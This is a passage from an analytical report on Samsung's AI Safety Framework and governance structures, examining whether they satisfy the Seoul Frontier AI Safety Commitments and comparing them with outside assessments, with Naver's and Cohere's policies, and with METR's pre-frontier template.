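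The other process, safety evaluation and red teaming, tests the model itself. Evaluators use public benchmarks to measure problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthful answers, while a red team looks for ways to attack the model. The work has four phases:

1. **Planning.** The evaluators and the model's developers decide which threats to consider, what to test and what resources they need.
2. **Analysis and design.** They assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and other models to compare it with, and design hostile tests.
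3. **Evaluation and testing.** They run manual and automated tests, with the red team working in an isolated environment so that it cannot disrupt live products. Developers receive interim reports and can respond.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one. The evaluators plan a second assessment to check that it worked.

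This is a recognisable process for finding and fixing product faults. But Samsung does not name the benchmarks or comparison models, or give a score that a model must reach before release.

Four components support the two processes. "Model & System" covers regular checks over a model's life, "Data Platform" covers secure data handling, "Tools" covers monitoring and evaluation software, and "AI Governance" covers the internal rules on using data and models. An AI Strategy Team runs the framework with other departments and updates it when laws change. Samsung does not say who leads the team or how many people are on it.

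### Principles, committees and certificates

The framework's emphasis on fairness, transparency and accountability comes from ethics principles that Samsung adopted in 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*. In 2018, Samsung joined the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and other organisations that studies how to develop AI responsibly (Samsung, 2018).

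The principles, as now worded, commit Samsung to avoiding unfair bias, making AI accessible, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and explaining AI decisions as far as technically feasible. Safety comes under accountability, where Samsung promises to take precautions in proportion to the risk and to protect against hacking.

Samsung's robot vacuum cleaner is an example of this in practice. Samsung gradually added more dog breeds to the machine's data as it went on sale in new regions, which the company counted as fairness. For transparency, only the owner could check what the machine had recognised, and it kept the information for no more than 24 hours. For accountability, Samsung encrypted personal data and restricted access to it.

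Samsung has changed who oversees the principles. In Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an earlier undated document, an AI Ethics Council took important issues to the Sustainable Management Committee, which sat under the board of directors. By June 2026 an AI Governance Council had taken its place. Its members include the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the compliance team, and it reports to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive. (Samsung does not specify which of its two.)

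Under the new arrangement, AI risks are reported to someone who can delay a product. But a board committee is better placed to challenge management, and Samsung does not say whether the board still receives these reports.

The company also has an AI red team, which looks for malfunctions, misuse, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information". The last category comes closest to the severe risks in the Commitments, but Samsung does not define it. Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024, with special courses for AI experts.

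Samsung also cites a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The Korean Standards Association awarded it to the home appliance business in June 2023, after checking how the business handled security, fairness, transparency and quality from planning to disposal. But the standard was not published until 18 December 2023, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). The assessors presumably worked from a draft. The certificate covers appliances, so it is not evidence of how Samsung Research manages Gauss.

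The same limit applies to a newer award. In March 2026 the Norwegian certification company Nemko gave its AI Trust Mark to Samsung's remote diagnosis service for appliances, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea*. Nemko's review draws on the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

### Later codes and Korean law

Samsung's June 2026 web page on its international work covers the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and committees that write technical standards. It does not mention the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or the commitments from the 2026 Delhi summit, and it predates the Paris Call of November 2026. The page may not be a complete record, so it is unclear whether Samsung has joined any of the three.

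Samsung doesn't discuss South Korea's AI Basic Act in its published policies, although the law has been in force since January 2026. The policies therefore don't show which of the act's duties Samsung believes apply to Gauss.

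## Whether Samsung has kept its Seoul commitments

Samsung says it has kept the Seoul AI Business Pledge, but this claim does not cover the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung repeats the claim in its latest sustainability report (Samsung, 2026), again citing the Paris summit and its AI Safety Framework.

This is reasonable as a claim about the pledge, because parts of it, such as continued investment, have no end point and no company can finish fulfilling them. Samsung could also make a fair case under the Commitments. It announced a safety framework in the month of the Paris summit, while six other signatories still had none by December 2025. It also describes a process that looks usable, with a red team, repeat tests and responsibility that runs up to the chief executive.

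The mention of Paris suggests that Samsung had the Commitments' deadline in mind, since the pledge has none. Whoever wrote the claim may have confused the two documents, or Samsung may have preferred to claim credit under the easier one. Samsung has published nothing that shows which explanation is correct.

### How outside groups judged the framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the policies that companies have published under the Commitments. The Commitments had 20 signatories by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* credited 12 of them with a policy, named six that had none, and put IBM and Samsung in neither group. METR wrote that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. It wrote only one thing about Samsung, that the company had published an on-device framework.

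METR gave no reason for leaving Samsung off the main list, though the pairing with IBM suggests that it thought the document was about something else. A footnote in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had treated the IBM and Samsung documents more favorably, describing them as "similar" to the 12 policies and as responses to the Commitments. METR accepted that Samsung had responded, but never counted the response as a frontier policy.

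The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit technology watchdog, was harsher about the signatories in general. On 19 February 2025, nine days after what it took to be the deadline, it announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

The announcement lists Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten, but does not include Samsung's grade or the grading criteria. Samsung is almost certainly also one of the ten. In its framework, Meta sets risk thresholds and promises to stop development if a model reaches the worst one and no safeguard is enough, yet the Midas Project still judged the framework inadequate. Samsung's framework has neither feature. An F for Samsung is plausible, but that is a guess, especially as it is unclear from the announcement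 whether every company received a grade. No later grade for Samsung has been found.

The criticism that Samsung did not meet "every component" is weak by itself, because The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The more important questions are how much of the promise Samsung kept and whether it had to keep it at all.

### Does a company without a frontier model owe a framework?

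Samsung could reply that the Commitments never covered its models, though it does not appear to have made this argument in public.

The defence of Samsung starts with a footnote, reproduced by AGORA, that limits the Commitments to frontier models. Gauss very probably isn't a frontier model. If it isn't, Samsung has no model that it must assess or might have to halt.

A small model that summarises messages on a phone is unlikely to be much help to someone building a weapon. It is far more likely to leak personal information or make a mistake, and Samsung's framework focuses on harms of that kind. On this view, the Commitments required nothing of Samsung, but it published a useful framework anyway.

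The defence is strong for commitments I to IV, which are all about models. It is weaker for the duty to publish, because all the named organisations undertake to develop their frontier models responsibly and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". A defender can still argue that "this" refers back to frontier models, so a company without one has nothing to demonstrate, but the grammar alone doesn't settle the matter.

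The circumstances suggest that Samsung took on the wider duty. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time that all 16 companies had said they would publish their frameworks before the summit in France, and Samsung does not appear to have asked for an exception. Ten of those 16, including smaller developers such as Cohere, G42 and Naver, later published policies that METR recognises. It would also be odd for Samsung to sign promises that had no effect on it.

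A company is supposed to decide what risks would be intolerable before it builds a model that poses them, since a threshold chosen afterwards is easy to adjust to fit the finished model. A company below the frontier therefore has a reason to publish its thresholds early, when committing to them requires little sacrifice.

Even if the defence is right, Samsung should have explained publicly why the promises did not apply to it, but it has published no such explanation. It could have met the Commitments' request for public explanations with one paragraph stating that none of its models is at the frontier, how it knows this, and what it will do if that changes.

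The definition of frontier AI is also a weak guide to safety because it shifts as the best models improve. The most advanced models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of May 2024. A model can therefore fall further behind the frontier while overtaking the models that worried governments when the companies signed. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after a better model comes out. The newest Gauss models may well beat the leading models of early 2024 on some tests, but nobody outside Samsung can tell without published scores.

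The most sensible reading is probably that Samsung owed a framework about severe risks, but that a short one would have done.

### The eight promises, one by one

Lists of which companies have published a safety policy can distract from what the policies contain. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the Commitments but complained that people paid almost no attention to the content of companies' existing safety policies and tended to discuss only which companies had a plan.

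Suppose, then, that the promises do apply to Gauss. These are the results of comparing them with Samsung's framework, its ethics page and its 2026 sustainability report:

| Promise | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Partly met | Samsung tests each model and repeats the tests over the model's life, but the framework names no severe risk |
| II. Set thresholds | Omitted | Samsung gives no level at which a risk would be intolerable |
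| III. Explain safeguards | Partly met | Developers can retrain or replace a model, but there is nothing on guarding unreleased weights |
| IV. Plan for a crossed threshold | Omitted | Samsung gives no condition for halting development or abandoning a release |
| V. Keep investing | Partly met | Evaluators check that fixes worked, and Samsung helps to write standards, but it publishes no plans for testing severe risks |
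| VI. Assign responsibility | Partly met | Samsung names the teams and committees, but not the people or resources |
| VII. Tell the public | Partly met | Samsung describes its process, but publishes no results |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Omitted | Samsung does not say whether outsiders help to assess its models or its framework |

Samsung comes closest to keeping Promise I, but its evaluators look for too narrow a range of risks. The framework does not mention biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, and these risks need different tests from toxicity or bias. A polite, unbiased model could still be good at correcting a laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen, and a toxicity benchmark would not detect this.

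According to Samsung's ethics page, its red team also looks for misuse and "dangerous information", so Samsung might argue that this promise is covered. That term could include instructions for making weapons, but it could equally mean harmful medical advice or directions for a dangerous prank. The promise would be much easier to judge if Samsung published the list of topics its red team tests.

The framework comes closest to meeting commitment IV by letting developers replace a flawed model with a safer one. But the developers themselves choose the remedy, and Samsung does not say what happens if no remedy works.

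Samsung's silence on halting looked more unusual in early 2025 than it does now. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a July 2026 assessment from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Those retreats are a reason to expect less from promise IV across the industry. Samsung still falls short of the four, though, because they had written down their conditions for pausing, which let outsiders see them retreat.

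Samsung has more to show on promise VI. The sustainability report goes further than the ethics page: according to the report, key issues reach the Sustainability Committee of the board of directors. That would answer the worry that Samsung had taken the board out of the process. However, the sentence refers to the "AI Ethics Council", the old name for what the same report elsewhere calls the AI Governance Council, so it may be left over from the earlier arrangement. Good lines of responsibility also only help with severe risks if someone in the line has the job of looking for those risks.

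The exceptions to promise VII could excuse Samsung for not publishing its test scores. They seem less likely to excuse it for not saying whether it has any thresholds, since that would be unlikely to reveal a secret. Under the Commitments, companies should also share what they cannot publish with trusted bodies, such as their home government, as appropriate. Samsung may have done this with the South Korean government, and the public would not necessarily know.

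The omission under promise VIII would be the easiest to fix, because a sentence saying that outsiders play no part would be enough. Samsung does run a portal where anyone can report security flaws in its products, which fits the Commitments' list of good practices, but reporting a bug in a phone is different from examining the risks of the model inside it.

Samsung therefore meets none of the eight promises in full. Its most serious omission is thresholds. Without them, Samsung can show that it looks for and fixes problems, but outsiders cannot check whether a given model was safe enough to release.

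### The comparison with Naver, and with Cohere

Naver, the other South Korean signatory, also calls its document an AI Safety Framework, and METR lists it as a frontier policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) checks the 12 recognised policies for nine common elements and finds five of them in Naver's: safeguards for deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

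METR finds no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, no measures to protect model weights, no conditions for halting development, and no plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. So Naver may also fall short of promise II, although the Commitments allow a company to define thresholds by something other than capability. The important difference from Samsung is that Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example, and sets out when the company would hold a model back.

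Naver, also a Korean company with other main businesses, wrote about severe risks by the same deadline or soon after, since METR already listed its policy in March 2025. This undermines the idea that Samsung could not have been expected to do the same. However, the two companies may not have had equal reason to do so, because their models may differ in size and use.

Cohere is a better comparison for Samsung. METR finds only four of the nine elements in Cohere's framework and notes that it concentrates on dangers to Cohere's business customers. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are closer to Samsung's everyday product risks than to the loss-of-control risk in Naver's framework. On a generous count, Samsung's document would have perhaps three of the nine elements (safeguards, accountability and updates), so Samsung could fairly question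 why the list includes Cohere but not Samsung.

METR may list Cohere's policy and not Samsung's because Cohere addresses the theft of model weights and presents its document as a policy for frontier models, while Samsung presents its own as a policy for consumer devices. Still, the two documents differ less than METR's list makes it seem. METR warns that listing a policy does not endorse its substance, so Samsung's absence is better evidence of what its framework covers than of how good it is.

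### What Samsung could have published

METR has also drafted a template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are well behind the best, which is roughly Samsung's position. It defines catastrophic risks as, for example, those that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It lets a company avoid most of the expensive testing as long as cheap tests show that its models are too weak to pose these risks.

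The company first checks that three things are true of its most advanced models:

1. **General ability is low.** The model scores below a set level on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests a level below the leading models of early 2024.
2. **Dangerous ability is low.** The model also scores well below experts and leading models on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
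3. **The training data are ordinary.** The company has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

If all three hold, the company can treat the model as safe to develop and release, at least with regard to catastrophic risk. It publishes the scores with each release and forecasts how much more computation it could use in training before a model crossed a threshold. It discusses the results with an outside auditor every three to six months.

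For example, one of the biology tests is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 57.4%. METR lets the company set the limit, but wants it to be significantly lower than both scores. If Samsung chose 45%, a Gauss model that scored 35% would be under the limit and one that scored 50% would exceed it, even if it was far behind the leading models of its time.

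If any of the three conditions fails, stricter rules apply immediately. The company must tell its chief executive and the auditor, and begin thorough tests for hazardous abilities. It must repeat the tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computation of the last one tested. Before making a leading model larger, it must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the larger model's abilities will not exceed what the safeguards can handle, and have a third party approve it. If the safeguards are not ready, development must stop until they are.

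This design avoids the problem with the Commitments' moving definition, because the limits stay where the company set them unless it publicly changes them. If Samsung's newest models do beat those of early 2024, the stricter rules would already apply to them. That could be inconvenient for Samsung, but a framework ought to reveal it.

Samsung already has most of the process in place. Its evaluators would have to add a few tests on biology and hacking, write down a limit for each, and publish the scores. The later stages would cost more, but Samsung would need them only if a model crossed a limit.

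The template has no official standing, so Samsung did not break a promise by ignoring it. METR calls it illustrative and repeats in *Published company policies*, the current version of its list, that it is not a recommendation. The template does show that a company far behind the frontier can write about severe risks without claiming that its phone models will soon cause a catastrophe.

### What would settle the disagreements

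The biggest disagreement is over whether the Commitments required Samsung to publish a framework about severe risks. METR and the Midas Project can't settle this because neither wrote the Commitments. The British and South Korean governments could settle it by releasing the drafting record or saying what they told companies without frontier models. Anything Samsung wrote to those governments when it signed would be even stronger evidence, because it would show what the company thought it was promising.

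Samsung could clarify which promise it claims to have kept by adding the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to its ethics page and saying whether it considers them fulfilled or inapplicable. A dated copy of the framework would settle the smaller question of whether it was on time or slightly late, since Samsung gives only February 2025 as the announcement date and the Midas Project counted 10 February as the deadline.

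Only Samsung has the facts needed to judge the defence that Gauss is too weak to matter. Figures for training computation would help, but scores on the kind of tests in METR's template would be more useful, because they are direct evidence of how dangerous a model is. The scores would have to cover the largest model Samsung uses internally, as well as the ones small enough for a phone.

It is also possible that Samsung has unpublished thresholds. South Korea's government could check by examining, in confidence, the company's release criteria and its red team's definition of "dangerous information." If the thresholds exist, Samsung's main failure is not disclosing them, which it could quickly correct. If they don't, the company has yet to decide which risks from its own models it would refuse to accept.
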